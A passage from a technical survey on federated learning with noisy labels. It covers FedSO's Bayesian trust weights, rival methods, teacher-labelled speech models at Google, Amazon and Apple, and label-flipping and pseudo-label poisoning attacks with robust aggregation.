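$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{(q_j/m_j)\,\pi_j\,T_{jj}}{\sum_{c\neq j} (q_c/m_c)\,\pi_c\,T_{cj}} .$$

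Now let $\alpha_c = q_c/(1-q_j)$, the teacher's probability for class $c$ once $j$ is ruled out. Replacing $q_c$ with $(1-q_j)\,\alpha_c$ separates the teacher's part from the client's:

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{q_j}{1-q_j}\times\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{(\pi_j/m_j)\,T_{jj}}{\sum_{c\neq j}\alpha_c\,(\pi_c/m_c)\,T_{cj}} .$$

The first factor is the teacher's odds that the label is right. The second, $\lambda$, compares how often the client labels class $j$ correctly with how often it gives the label $j$ to the classes that have higher probability under the teacher.

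### The same prediction at different clients

Peng and colleagues work through a case with 100 classes and 40% wrong labels, in which the teacher gives the label a probability of only 0.05. It is easiest to follow by counting. Among 10,000 images with this prediction, 500 truly belong to class $j$, and the client labels 300 of them correctly. The other 9,500 belong to other classes, and the trust depends on how many of those the client also labels $j$:

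| Client's errors | Correctly labelled $j$ | Wrongly labelled $j$ | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all wrong classes | 300 | 38 | 0.89 |
| All go from the teacher's preferred classes to $j$ | 300 | 3,800 | 0.07 |
| Never go from those classes to $j$ | 300 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the first row, $\lambda$ is $0.6/(0.4/99) = 148.5$, which raises the teacher's odds from 0.053 to 7.8. When a client's errors are random, they rarely produce this particular label, so even a small probability from the teacher is good evidence that the label is right. In the second row, $\lambda$ is only $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and the label remains doubtful.

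Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and an out-of-fold teacher gives the truck labelled "automobile" a probability of 0.7 for truck, 0.2 for automobile and 0.1 for the other eight classes combined. If the client confuses only trucks with automobiles, the label's trust is 0.30. If its errors are spread evenly, the trust is 0.77. The calculation is correct, since 77% of the labels in this situation would be right, but this truck's label is among the 23% that are wrong.

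If the teacher has memorized a wrong label, Bayes' rule increases trust in it further, because the formula treats the prediction as evidence about the image although it mostly repeats the label. Suppose the label is automobile and the teacher gives automobile 0.9 and truck 0.1. Even at the client that often confuses the two, $\lambda$ is 1.5, so the odds rise from 9 to 13.5 and the trust from 0.90 to 0.93.

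### How a client estimates its own errors

Each client has to estimate its true class frequencies, $\pi$, and its transition matrix, $T$. The initial estimates treat all classes as equally common and half of the client's labels as correct. The client then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities of the true classes for each image, adds these up to get new estimates of $\pi$ and $T$, and repeats until the estimates settle. For example, if the teacher predicts "truck" for many images labelled "automobile", the estimated rate at which trucks are labelled as automobiles rises.

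A client with few images could easily fit such a matrix to chance patterns, so FedSO pulls the estimate towards a standard matrix. The client uses held-out labels to choose how strong the pull should be. It also divides each half into three parts and scores each part with estimates from the other two, so a label does not influence the estimates used to score it.

FedSO also requires at least half of each class's labels at a client to be right. Otherwise, the estimates could swap two classes, treating every "truck" label as a mislabeled automobile and vice versa. Human annotators can fail to meet this requirement. For a quarter of the classes in CIFAR-100N, the annotators gave fewer than half of the images the right label.

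### Crossing the predictions with the inference

FedSO combines out-of-fold predictions with an inference from each client's errors. To test whether it needs both, Peng and colleagues trained students with every combination. They divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among 20 clients and made 40% of each client's labels wrong, with different wrong classes at each client. In the table, "Probability" means the teacher's probability for a label was used directly as that label's weight, and "Bayes" means the client first applied the formula above.

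| Prediction | Weight | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal for all labels | 82.14% | 62.41% |
| Teacher trained on the label | Probability | 86.23% | 64.96% |
| Teacher trained on the label | Bayes | 85.49% | 63.30% |
| Out-of-fold teacher | Probability | 85.78% | 61.41% |
| Out-of-fold teacher | Bayes (FedSO) | 87.84% | 68.03% |

On CIFAR-100, the inference raises accuracy from 61.41% to 68.03% with out-of-fold predictions but lowers it from 64.96% to 63.30% when the teacher has trained on the labels. Without the inference, out-of-fold predictions used directly as weights do worse than equal weights on the same dataset.

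The next table shows why. It counts a label as accepted if its weight is at least 0.5.

| Prediction and weight | Wrong labels accepted, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Right labels rejected, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the label, probability | 26.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 19.4% |
| Trained on the label, Bayes | 62.7% | 96.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Out-of-fold, probability | 2.8% | 0.1% | 44.3% | 70.9% |
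| Out-of-fold, Bayes (FedSO) | 7.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 11.7% |

The inference accepts almost every wrong label on CIFAR-100 if its teacher has trained on the labels. That teacher had memorized 59.2% of the wrong labels, while the out-of-fold teacher predicted only 0.6% of them. But judging labels by the out-of-fold teacher's probabilities alone would reject most of the right ones, because the teacher is rarely confident in any of 100 similar classes. In one CIFAR-10 example, a fire truck was labelled "horse", and the teacher that had trained on that label gave it a probability of 0.94. FedSO rejected the label. In another example, FedSO accepted the correct label "cat" even though the out-of-fold teacher gave it a probability of only 0.08.

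The students' memorization on CIFAR-100 follows the same pattern. The student memorized 41.1% of the wrong labels with equal weights, 36.3% with Bayes' rule applied to the predictions of a teacher that had trained on the labels, and 5.5% with FedSO. Using the out-of-fold probabilities alone reduced memorization further, to 1.2%, but it also discarded difficult correct examples, so that student learned only 73.3% of the correctly labelled images, compared with 94.7% under FedSO.

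INCV and Confident Learning, two older methods for pooled data, had the same difficulty. They also use out-of-fold predictions, but to decide which labels to keep. A federated version of INCV that started from FedSO's encoder reached 86.2% on CIFAR-10, only 1.6 points below FedSO, but its 62.2% on CIFAR-100 was no better than equal weights. Confident Learning, trained from scratch as in its original design, kept just 30% of the CIFAR-100 labels, although 60% were right.

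### Why judging a label is easier than replacing it

The formula also gives a probability for every other class, so FedSO could relabel. Peng and colleagues tested this by replacing each label with a trust below 0.5 with the most probable class and then giving all examples equal weight. Accuracy fell by 1.52 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.81 on CIFAR-100:

| Use of the trust | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
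| Weight every label (FedSO) | 87.84% | 68.03% |
| Drop labels with a trust below 0.5 | 87.32% | 67.04% |
| Replace labels with a trust below 0.5 | 86.32% | 64.22% |

Dropping the doubtful labels worked better than replacing them, by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 points on CIFAR-100. The replacements therefore did more harm than good, even though they came from a model that had not memorized the labels.

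Suppose a CIFAR-100 image of a bus has the label "rose", and the client's errors are spread evenly. The teacher gives bus 0.35, pickup truck 0.30, streetcar 0.25 and rose 0.001. The trust of "rose" is 0.13, so the label is probably wrong. "Bus" is the most probable replacement, but its probability is only 0.30 once the given label is taken into account, so relabelling would train the student on a wrong label in 70% of such cases. The transition matrix doesn't help to choose between the three vehicles, because under evenly spread errors each is equally likely to be mislabelled "rose". FedSO would instead give "rose" a small weight.

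Relabelling should be easier at a client that confuses only one pair of classes, since the label then nearly determines the true class. Nine of the 20 CIFAR-10 clients confused only one pair, compared with one of the CIFAR-100 clients, which may partly explain why relabelling did less harm on CIFAR-10. The test used the simplest form of relabelling. A rule that replaced a label only when the new class had a probability of at least 0.9, as FedGR requires, might have done less harm.

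Peng and colleagues also prove that if the trust values are exact, the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on the correctly labelled examples alone. This proof assumes unlimited data, as does the guarantee for forward correction. A real network, trained on limited data, can still memorize a wrong label that has a low weight.

FedSO therefore also uses symmetric cross-entropy, a loss that gives less weight to labels the student rates as unlikely. Before the trust weight is applied, each example's gradient with respect to the student's logits is the usual $p - y$ multiplied by $0.1 + 9.2\,p_j$, where $p_j$ is the student's probability for the label. That factor is about 25 times as large when $p_j$ is 0.5 as when it is 0.01. With ordinary cross-entropy, the FedSO student memorized 22.4% of the wrong CIFAR-100 labels instead of 5.5%, and its accuracy was 63.8% instead of 68.0%. Symmetric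 cross-entropy without trust weights reached 62.4%, so both the loss and the weights contribute to FedSO's accuracy.

### How much the client-specific estimates add

Most of the benefit on CIFAR-100 comes from applying Bayes' rule, even with the same class frequencies and transition matrix for every client. With these shared estimates, accuracy was 66.97%, 5.6 points higher than with the out-of-fold probabilities alone. Using separate estimates for each client added another 1.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the shared estimates added 0.8 points and the client-specific ones another 1.2.

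Knowing which classes a client holds helped more than knowing how it mislabels them. When clients kept their own class frequencies but shared a transition matrix, accuracy fell by 0.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on CIFAR-100. When they shared class frequencies but kept their own matrices, it fell by 0.78 and 1.06 points. A client's own matrix helped most at clients where all mislabeled examples of a class received the same wrong label.

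But using local class frequencies can count against rare classes. If a client has few ships, a "ship" label there starts with low odds of being right. Peng and colleagues examined labels that a client used less than half as often as the federation did. On CIFAR-100, 81% of those labels were wrong. Using local frequencies reduced the share of wrong labels that FedSO accepted from 13.4% to 2.1%, but increased the share of correct labels that it rejected from 14.3% to 32.5%.

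A similar problem may have affected ICH, the brain-scan dataset. Epidural bleeding, the rarest type, accounts for 2.4% of the training images, and the FedSO student recognized 5.2% of such cases in the test set. FedRG, the next most accurate method overall, recognized 9.6%. FedSO did better than FedRG on each of the other four types of bleeding and had a higher average across all five.

### Errors that the out-of-fold teacher repeats

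On human-labelled data, teachers that had trained on the wrong labels repeated 64.2% of them on CIFAR-10N and 68.1% on CIFAR-100N. Out-of-fold teachers still repeated 12 to 13%, because they had learned the same confusions from other images.

The client's transition matrix cannot fully make up for the rest. It can reduce trust in "automobile" labels at a client that often gives them to trucks, but the client detects these errors using the teacher's predictions. If the teacher also classifies those trucks as automobiles, the matrix does not include the errors.

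With artificial errors, the probability that a randomly chosen correct label had a higher trust value than a randomly chosen wrong one was 97.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on CIFAR-100. With human errors, it fell to 94.4% and 88.9%, and on CIFAR-100N the trust values were also too high on average.

Shared artificial errors did surprisingly little harm. When all clients on CIFAR-10 chose their wrong classes from a common ranking, wrong labels' share of the total weight rose from 6.9% to 12.4%. FedSO lost only 0.5 points of accuracy, while a student with equal weights lost 2.1. This test used a single random seed.

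FedSO reached 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10N and 61.4% on CIFAR-100N, higher than any method it was compared with. It is unclear how much the trust weights contributed, because Peng and colleagues ran the crossed experiment and the relabelling test only with artificial errors. On CIFAR-100 with artificial errors, starting from the encoder pretrained without labels raised the accuracy of symmetric cross-entropy from 54.6% to 62.4%, a larger gain than the trust weights then added.

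### Assumptions and cost

The formula assumes that a client's errors depend only on the true class, but human errors also depend on the image. If annotators mislabel 10% of trucks overall but 50% of the small vans in that class, the matrix will understate the error rate for the vans, and FedSO will rely too heavily on their wrong labels.

FedSO also assumes that a class looks the same at every client. A hospital with an unusual scanner may send images that the teachers recognize poorly, and its correct labels could then lose weight. The teachers also can't distinguish an error from a different labeling convention. If one hospital counts borderline cases as disease and the others do not, the teachers' predictions will make that hospital's labels look wrong.

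On CIFAR-10, FedSO takes 420 rounds instead of 200: 100 for the encoder, 60 for each of the two teachers and 200 for the student. Each teacher uses only about 45% of the data, because clients hold back some for calibration, so the teachers' 120 rounds need about as much computation as 54 ordinary rounds. Cutting each teacher's training from 60 rounds to 20 did not lower accuracy and would save 80 rounds of communication.

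When CIFAR-10 was split among 100 clients instead of 20, the share of the total weight that went to wrong labels rose only from 7.1% to 10.1%, even though the smallest client had 116 images. The labels, class frequencies and matrices stay on the client, which sends only the models and a few summary numbers.

### Two other attempts at independent evidence

FedRG and FedCova, both from 2026, also try to keep a label from influencing its own check. They do so less completely:

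| Method | Did the features learn from the label? | Did the standard of comparison learn from it? |
|---|---|---|
| FedSO | No | No |
| FedRG | Not for the first 150 rounds, but afterwards | Yes, if FedRG had judged the label correct |
| FedCova | Yes | Mostly not at the five noisiest clients, but yes at the others |

FedRG, by Wen and colleagues, starts with the same kind of contrastive learning as FedSO. Each client then sorts its images into clusters by their features, without using the labels, and checks whether an image's label fits its cluster. If $\gamma_{ig}$ is the probability that image $i$ belongs to cluster $g$, and $\beta_{jg}$ is the share of images labelled $j$ that lie in that cluster, the score of a label $y_i$ is

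$$s_i = \sum_g \beta_{y_i g}\,\gamma_{ig} .$$

A truck labelled "automobile" should get a low score, because most images with that label lie in other clusters. The client fits two bell curves to the scores and flags the labels in the low-scoring group. FedRG then trains on all labels unchanged, using symmetric cross-entropy, and adds forward correction for the flagged ones. Each client learns its own transition matrix for this correction.

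The clusters are independent of the labels only at the start. In *Supplementary Material for FedRG* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), after the first 150 rounds, the network trains for another 350 on the given labels, including those it has flagged, while the clients keep refitting the clusters to the changing features. A memorized label can therefore move an image towards the wrong cluster. The client also updates the shares $\beta$ using only labels that FedRG has judged correct, so an early misjudgement can affect later ones.

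For example, suppose a client has 100 trucks and 20 automobiles and labels 40 of the trucks "automobile". Even if the clusters separate the two classes perfectly, 40 of the 60 images labelled "automobile" lie in the truck cluster, so the mislabelled trucks score 0.67 and the real automobiles 0.33. FedRG would probably flag the real automobiles, and updating $\beta$ without them would strengthen the mistake, which is a case of confirmation bias.

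FedSO could handle this client better because its teachers learn what automobiles look like from other clients. Suppose the client has estimated its errors correctly. If a teacher gives a real automobile a probability of 0.9 for automobile and 0.1 for truck, the label's trust is 0.82. If the image is a truck mislabelled as an automobile and the teacher's probabilities are reversed, the label's trust is 0.05.

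FedRG still did well on average in conditions like these. Wen and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly among ten clients and applied 40% pair-flip noise within each client's own classes. FedRG reached 61.5% accuracy, compared with 44.4% for FedAvg. Part of FedRG's advantage comes from pretraining, though. With symmetric noise that followed the same pattern at every client, FedRG reached 63.3%, while symmetric cross-entropy reached 59.2%, or 61.3% when it started from FedRG's pretrained network.

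On CIFAR-100, FedRG's results depended on the type of noise. In its best round, it reached 58.9% with pair flips shared by all clients, 10.5 points more than symmetric cross-entropy alone. With shared symmetric noise, it reached 53.5%, 5.6 points less than symmetric cross-entropy alone. FedRG used 50 clusters for 100 classes, so some classes had to share a cluster, but nobody has tested whether this caused the shortfall.

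### What FedCova's subtraction removes

FedCova, by Zhong and colleagues, replaces labels using an "external corrector", which is its covariance classifier with the client's own share subtracted. If the federation has $N_j$ images labelled $j$, of which client $k$ holds $n_{kj}$, the corrector's matrix for that class is

$$\Sigma_j^{(-k)} = \frac{N_j\,\Sigma_j - n_{kj}\,\Sigma_{kj}}{N_j - n_{kj}} ,$$

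where $\Sigma_j$ is the global matrix and $\Sigma_{kj}$ the client's. If the client holds 300 of 1,000 images labelled "automobile", the corrector relies on the other 700. But if a hospital has 45 of the federation's 50 scans of a rare disease, only five remain to judge its labels. If it has all 50, the formula divides by zero.

In the experiments, the network that computes the features trained on every client's given labels for 200 rounds before the first correction. By then it could have memorized some wrong labels and placed the mislabeled images near others with the same label. FedSO avoids this by training a separate teacher for each half of the data.

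Every 30 rounds, Zhong and colleagues corrected labels at the ten noisiest of the 20 clients, but they subtracted each client's own matrices only at the five noisiest. The server carries over part of the global matrices from each round to the next, so subtracting a client's current matrices probably leaves traces of its earlier ones.

In these tests, with 60% of clients noisy and symmetric errors, correction reduced the share of wrong labels in the whole federation from 34.4% to 11.2%, and from 40.3% to 18.2% on a different split of the data. FedCova relabelled only where errors were common, so it had relatively few correct labels to spoil, and other clients' data can correct random errors most easily. Zhong and colleagues did not report the same counts for asymmetric errors, where the clients still included in the corrector could share the mistake.

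## Speech systems on real devices: a separate teacher supplies the labels

FedSO's teachers never trained on the labels they are used to check, but they did learn from other labels at the same clients. A phone that listens for a phrase such as "Hey Google" has no labels, because nobody marks which of its recordings contain the phrase. Google's researchers therefore trained a teacher on annotated recordings from elsewhere and used its predictions as labels. Such a teacher cannot have memorized a phone's wrong labels, but it makes its own errors, and there are no given labels on the phone to compare with its predictions.

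### What the teacher's labels cost

*Training Keyword Spotting Models on Non-IID Data with Federated Learning* (Hard, Partridge and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of these errors in a simulation. The researchers had 1.5 million short recordings from 8,000 speakers and knew which ones contained a keyword. In the non-IID version, each simulated phone held recordings of one speaker, either all with a keyword or all without. The teacher had the same small architecture as the student, about 320,000 parameters, but had been trained centrally on additional data.

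Hard and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it falsely accepted about 0.2% of recordings without a keyword. On non-IID data, the student missed 1.39% of keywords when trained on true labels and 2.07% when trained on the teacher's labels, about 50% more. On IID data, the figures were 1.73% and 2.12%. They expected the gap to be smaller on real phones, where recordings match actual use and user feedback could supply a few labels.

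### What the phone keeps and discards

Two years later, Google ran the training on real phones, as Hard, Partridge and colleagues (2022) describe in *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training*. The teacher learned on a server from purchased recordings, YouTube audio and logged utterances. It then gave each short slice of a phone's recordings a soft pseudo-label. A student of the same size started from random parameters and learned from these labels.

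If the owner had opted in, the phone saved a clip whenever the Assistant activated or nearly did. Clips lasted 1.7 seconds on average, and the phone deleted them after 63 days. The median phone held 175 clips.

The phone also stored clues about whether a label was doubtful. One was whether the user seemed to repeat the keyword a few seconds later, which suggests that the phone had missed it. Another was whether a more powerful model on the server had accepted the clip. To find out how reliable these clues were, 117 people listened to their own clips and marked 11,908 of them:

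| Clues | Label they indicate | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Phone's model rejected the clip, no second attempt | No keyword | 91% |
| Voice not recognized, no second attempt, phone's score above 0.96 | Keyword | 89% |
| Voice not recognized, second attempt | Keyword | 88% |
| Server model accepted the clip | Keyword | 99% |

The phone trained only on clips that fitted one of these four descriptions and discarded the other 60%. It used the clues to select clips, while the teacher still supplied the labels. Hard and colleagues also tried correcting the teacher by setting its score to zero when it predicted a keyword but the clues suggested otherwise. This worked no better than discarding the clip. Similarly, in FedSO, dropping doubtful labels worked better than replacing them.

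The filter can also let through a teacher's mistake. Suppose the phone's model misses a keyword and the user gives up or types the request instead. The filter treats a rejected clip with no second attempt as reliable evidence of "no keyword". If the teacher misses the keyword too, the student trains on the wrong label. This is most likely for voices that both models recognize poorly.

### The live tests

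Hard and colleagues compared the resulting models on Android phones in everyday use. They had no true labels on the phones, so they counted certain kinds of interaction with the Assistant that tend to follow false or correct activations. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change relative to a centrally trained control model. "Averaged" means the final model was an average of several saved versions.

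| Training | False activations (proxy) | Correct activations (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| Central | −0.9% to +11% | +1.5% to +23% |
| Federated, averaged | −9.9% to −7.4% | −7.4% to −0.4% |
| Federated, filtered | −11% to −8.6% | −5.8% to +1.0% |
| Federated and central, averaged, filtered | −23% to −19% | −10% to +4.1% |

Federated training reduced the proxy for false activations, especially when combined with central training. Without filtering, correct activations also fell, and raising the activation threshold would have lowered both too. The benefit of filtering is unclear because the two purely federated models also differ in averaging and their intervals overlap. The researchers stopped the central test early and ran the combined one a month after the others, adjusting for changes in the control model.

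In tests on labelled recordings, by contrast, both purely federated training and filtering worsened the trade-off between missed keywords and false activations. Hard and colleagues suspect that these tests favoured central training because its data came from similar sources. That is plausible, but nobody can check it directly without true labels from the phones. The live tests also cannot measure how much the teacher's errors harmed performance, because no model was trained on true labels for the same clips.

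### Recordings the old system never kept

The saved clips are also a biased sample. The phone doesn't store sounds that are clearly not the keyword, and it presumably doesn't store a keyword that its model scored too low to count as a near-activation. No clips came from smart speakers, although the model also had to work on them. Google compensated by running 500,000 steps of central training alongside each federated round. It then averaged the two models, with a weight of 1.0 for the centrally trained model and 0.1 for the federated one, so the phones' share was only about 9%.

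Amazon has the same problem with detecting the word that activates its assistant. In *Wakeword Detection under Distribution Shifts*, Parthasarathi, Zeng and colleagues (2022) point out that the model on a device determines which recordings are available to train its successor. The teacher hasn't been trained on the new kind of recording either, so its uncertain predictions are especially unreliable. They train centrally and keep a pseudo-label only if the teacher's score is very high or very low. They then discard some positive examples so that the proportion of positives matches the human-labelled data, assuming the true proportion hasn't changed.

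The training data consisted of 8,000 hours of audio with human labels and an added 200,000 hours with teacher labels. At the same rate of missed keywords, the share of activations that were false fell by 14.3% on the new kind of recording and by 5.0% on the old kind. But there was no gain on old-style recordings that were hard for the teacher.

In a test with 1,000 hours of audio, a model trained only on teacher labels had a false share 21% higher than one trained on human labels, measured on the old kind of recording. Restoring the proportions reduced the difference to 3%. But rebalancing can only give more weight to existing recordings, and if the old system never responded to a person's voice, there may be no clips of that voice.

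### Frozen and changing teachers

Teachers also go out of date as people start using new words. *ILASR* (Chennupati, Rao and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon kept a speech recognition model current. The system uses federated averaging but runs in the cloud, where it deletes audio within ten minutes. A teacher with 122 million parameters transcribes the audio to train students with 60 or 90 million. If an update raises the error rate on an evaluation set, the system returns to the previous model.

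A student model trained on six months of audio from 2021, plus some older human transcripts, made 20.1% fewer word errors on speech with newly common words. On general speech, it made 1.2% fewer errors for 2021 but 1.2% more for 2018 and 2019. Because people transcribed the test recordings, these figures are more direct evidence than Google's live proxy metrics.

Although this teacher was separate from its students, it was still exposed to earlier models' mistakes, because an older teacher had transcribed three quarters of its 480,000 hours of training audio. The newer teacher was also not always the better choice. On messages from 2018 and 2019, it made 7.3% fewer errors than the older teacher, but the larger student improved by only 4.1% with its transcripts, compared with 7.1% with the older teacher's.

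A large teacher may not fit on a device. In *Federated Self-Learning with Weak Supervision for Speech Recognition*, Rao, Chennupati and colleagues (2023) instead used a slowly changing average of the global model as the teacher, starting from a well-trained version. They tested this on 4,500 hours of recordings from 800,000 Amazon devices. The error rate on new words fell by 8.3% with an updated teacher, though errors on general speech rose by 6.1%. A frozen teacher didn't improve the error rate on new words. When the teacher followed the student too quickly, training diverged. They attribute this to a feedback loop of errors, which is the confirmation bias that a separate teacher is supposed to avoid.

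Bae, Aldeneh and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR*, compared the options in simulations at Apple. The server had a small set of transcribed speech, and the clients had only audio. The table gives word error rates for three combinations of server and client data:

| Source of the clients' labels | Audiobooks, then audiobooks | Volunteers reading aloud, then TED talks | TED talks, then phone calls |
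|---|---|---|---|
| True transcripts | 7.4% | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| Frozen teacher | 17.7% | 33.6% | 30.0% |
| Average of global models | 13.2% | 11.1% | 25.6% |
| Client's current local model | 9.3% | 11.1% | 18.5% |

A frozen teacher cannot pick up the student's new errors, but it keeps making its own. As a teacher, the local model did at least as well as the global average, although RoFL's designers had warned that local pseudo-labels make clients drift apart. This is probably because the server kept training on correct transcripts between rounds. Without that training, the version with local labels diverged in the audiobook experiment. In the table, both changing teachers also benefit from larger server batches, so the choice of teacher alone doesn't explain the gap between them and the frozen teacher.

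Bae and colleagues used no real user data. No 2025 or 2026 paper found for this report describes a newer deployment in which a teacher labels speech for federated training, though companies may run such systems without publishing details.

### When the user's reaction is misleading

User behaviour could help correct a teacher's labels if it reliably indicates whether they are right. Rao and colleagues reason that if someone cancels or repeats a request, the transcript was probably wrong. They simulated this feedback by checking whether a transcript contained the details, such as a song title, that another speech system had found. Adding the simulated feedback to the updated teacher increased the improvement on new words from 8.3% to 12.1% and reduced the decline on general speech from 6.1% to 1.6%.

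They also tested training on noisy feedback alone. Let $M$ be 1 if a transcript contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Noise shifts this value towards the opposite one by $\mu$ on average, so the expected feedback is

$$\mathbb{E}[M'] = (1-2\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[M] + \mu .$$

As long as $\mu$ is below one half, the feedback pushes training in the right direction on average, but more weakly. At $\mu = 0.3$, it has 40% of its original strength. This calculation assumes that feedback is equally unreliable for right and wrong transcripts. In the experiment, perfect feedback lowered the error rate on new words by 14.5%, and the noisiest version lowered it by 4.4%.

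People don't necessarily behave that way. In *Federated Learning with Noisy User Feedback*, Sharma, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers whether a model had assigned the right topic to news articles. The workers approved 79% of the correct predictions but rejected only 55% of the wrong ones. At the model's test accuracy of 59%, about 72% of approved predictions would be correct. Approval is therefore useful evidence, but a model trained on approved predictions would still learn from many wrong labels.

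In a simulation with 15 clients, feedback of this quality raised accuracy from 59.1% to 65.0%, while perfect feedback raised it to 75.1%. When users approved half of the correct predictions and rejected half of the wrong ones, feedback did not improve accuracy.

Google tried a more informative kind of feedback on real phones, the text users edited after dictating it. *The Gift of Feedback* (Zhou, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2023) reports that training on all edited texts quickly ruined the model. Many edits were probably changes of mind rather than corrections. If someone dictates "meet at six" and changes it to "meet at seven", the new text no longer matches the audio.

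They then used only edited texts that contained one of 241 words the model was likely to get wrong, such as the names of people in the news. Training became stable, and the word error rate on sentences with these words fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. On general speech it rose from 4.4% to 4.6%, but averaging the new model with the original one removed this increase. The test sentences with these words were computer-generated speech, so the test doesn't measure how much recognition improved for the people whose corrections supplied the labels.

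## Clients that mislabel on purpose

The clients discussed so far mislabel by mistake, but some may do it deliberately, which researchers call data poisoning. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of email users who mark spam as legitimate to disrupt the training of their organization's spam filter. Apart from using false labels, such a client can follow the procedure exactly when it trains its model and sends it back.

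Different clients' honest mistakes partly cancel when the server averages their models, but attackers' errors add up because they all shift the model in the same way. The attackers don't have to communicate during training. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026), which studies image generators, assumes only that they share a rule about which class to relabel as which. The other classes stay intact, so overall quality scores can look normal.

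If the global model also corrects labels, attackers can affect honest clients' data. Suppose 30% of clients label all their trucks "automobile", and every client has equally many trucks. If the other clients then follow the global model and wrongly relabel 20% of their trucks, the share of trucks labelled "automobile" rises from 30% to 44%. A second pass at the same rate brings it to 55%, and "automobile" is now the most common label for trucks. (The numbers are invented.)

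### Label flipping

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues measured how label flipping affects plain federated averaging. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 clients, five of which trained in each of 200 rounds. In one test, the attackers labelled all their dog images "cat". Without attackers, the global model recognized about 69% of the dog images in the test set.

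| Share of clients that attack | Fall in the share of dogs recognized |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 points |
| 4% | 3.2 points |
| 10% | 7.9 points |
| 20% | 25.4 points |
| 30% | 49.5 points |
| 40% | 69.2 points |

When 40% of clients were attackers, the model recognized no dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. With 10% attackers, results for the other eight classes hardly changed.

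With 30% attackers, 70% of dogs still had the right label, so the size of the fall may seem surprising. One reason is that the errors go only one way. Suppose an ambiguous image is a dog with probability $q$ and otherwise a cat. If a share $m$ of dogs have the label "cat" and no cats have the label "dog", a well-calibrated model gives "dog" a probability of $(1-m)q$. It therefore predicts "dog" only if

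$$q > \frac{1}{2(1-m)} .$$

At $m = 0.3$, the image must be at least 71% likely to be a dog. Attackers also outnumber honest clients in some rounds by chance. When 15 of 50 clients are attackers and five take part in each round, this happens in about 15% of rounds.

The model recovered when the attackers left. If they took part only in the first 75 rounds, its final performance was about the same as without an attack. If they joined after round 75, the model recognized 57.5% of dogs when at least one attacker took part in the last round and 73.1% when none did.

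The global model may find it harder to recover from an attack when clients' data is relabelled. In the experiment by Tolpegin and colleagues, honest clients kept their correct labels, and the model could learn from them again once the attackers had gone. FedCorr overwrites labels, so a temporary error in the global model could leave lasting errors in honest clients' data. RoFL and FedDiv keep the original labels, so the model should recover more easily with them. These are inferences, since the experiment did not test relabelling.

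### Poisoned pseudo-labels

An attacker can also cause wrong pseudo-labels without supplying any labels. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed this on pooled data with only a few labelled images. He added unlabelled images that made a wrong pseudo-label spread, step by step, to one chosen image. On CIFAR-10 with 40 correct labels, poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data, about 50 images, was often enough. The attack succeeded in five of eight trials against UDA, a method with a confidence threshold of 0.95, and in seven of eight against the more accurate FixMatch. The poisoned models kept their normal test accuracy.

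Better training methods were more vulnerable. Attacks on older methods, which were about 60% accurate, rarely succeeded. The attack also succeeded less often when Carlini deliberately trained the newer methods less well. He suspects that better methods learn more from unlabelled data, including the poisoned part. Increasing the number of correct labels from 40 to 4,000 reduced successful attacks on MixMatch from five of eight to one, but attacks on FixMatch still succeeded seven times. Eight trials are too few to give precise rates, but the overall pattern is clear.

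Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data*, moved a similar attack to federated learning. Their server trains the global model on 10,000 correctly labelled images, and 100 clients use it to label their own data, keeping only pseudo-labels with a probability of at least 0.95. The table gives the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, with the same amount of poisoned data at one client or spread over 30:

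| Poisoned share of the data | One client, IID | 30 clients, IID | 30 clients, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| 1% | 70% | 94% | 99% |

The attack worked best when each client had only two classes. Liu, Yuan and colleagues think this concentration makes it easier to shift the boundary between classes. The server's correct labels did not prevent the attack, and methods such as RoFL and FedCorr have no such labels on the server.

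They also tested attackers who flipped pseudo-labels from "dog" to "cat". The attack failed at the lower poisoning rates, but at 1% it reduced accuracy by 6.5 points. This is a large effect, since misclassifying every dog would reduce accuracy by only 10 points. They argue that such an attack can grow stronger over time, because the damaged global model then gives honest clients worse pseudo-labels. This is confirmation bias that starts with an attacker's error. But they did not measure how much of the damage came from honest clients' pseudo-labels.

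### Robust aggregation

A server can try to limit attackers' influence by replacing the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose five clients send the values −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 2.2 for one parameter:

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds the values and divides by five | 0.50 |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest | 0.13 |
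| Krum | Keeps the one client model that is closest to its nearest neighbours | 0.00 |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the models | 0.10 |

If the fifth client is an attacker, all four alternative rules limit the damage. But if it is an honest hospital with unusual patients, the same rules discard what only its model has learned. The server receives only parameters, so it cannot tell the two cases apart by distance alone.

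FNBench measured this cost with ordinary label noise and no attackers. On CIFAR-10, with a Dirichlet split and symmetric noise of up to 40%, Krum had an F1 score of 34.10% and FedAvg 73.38%. The next table adds other settings from Jiang and colleagues:

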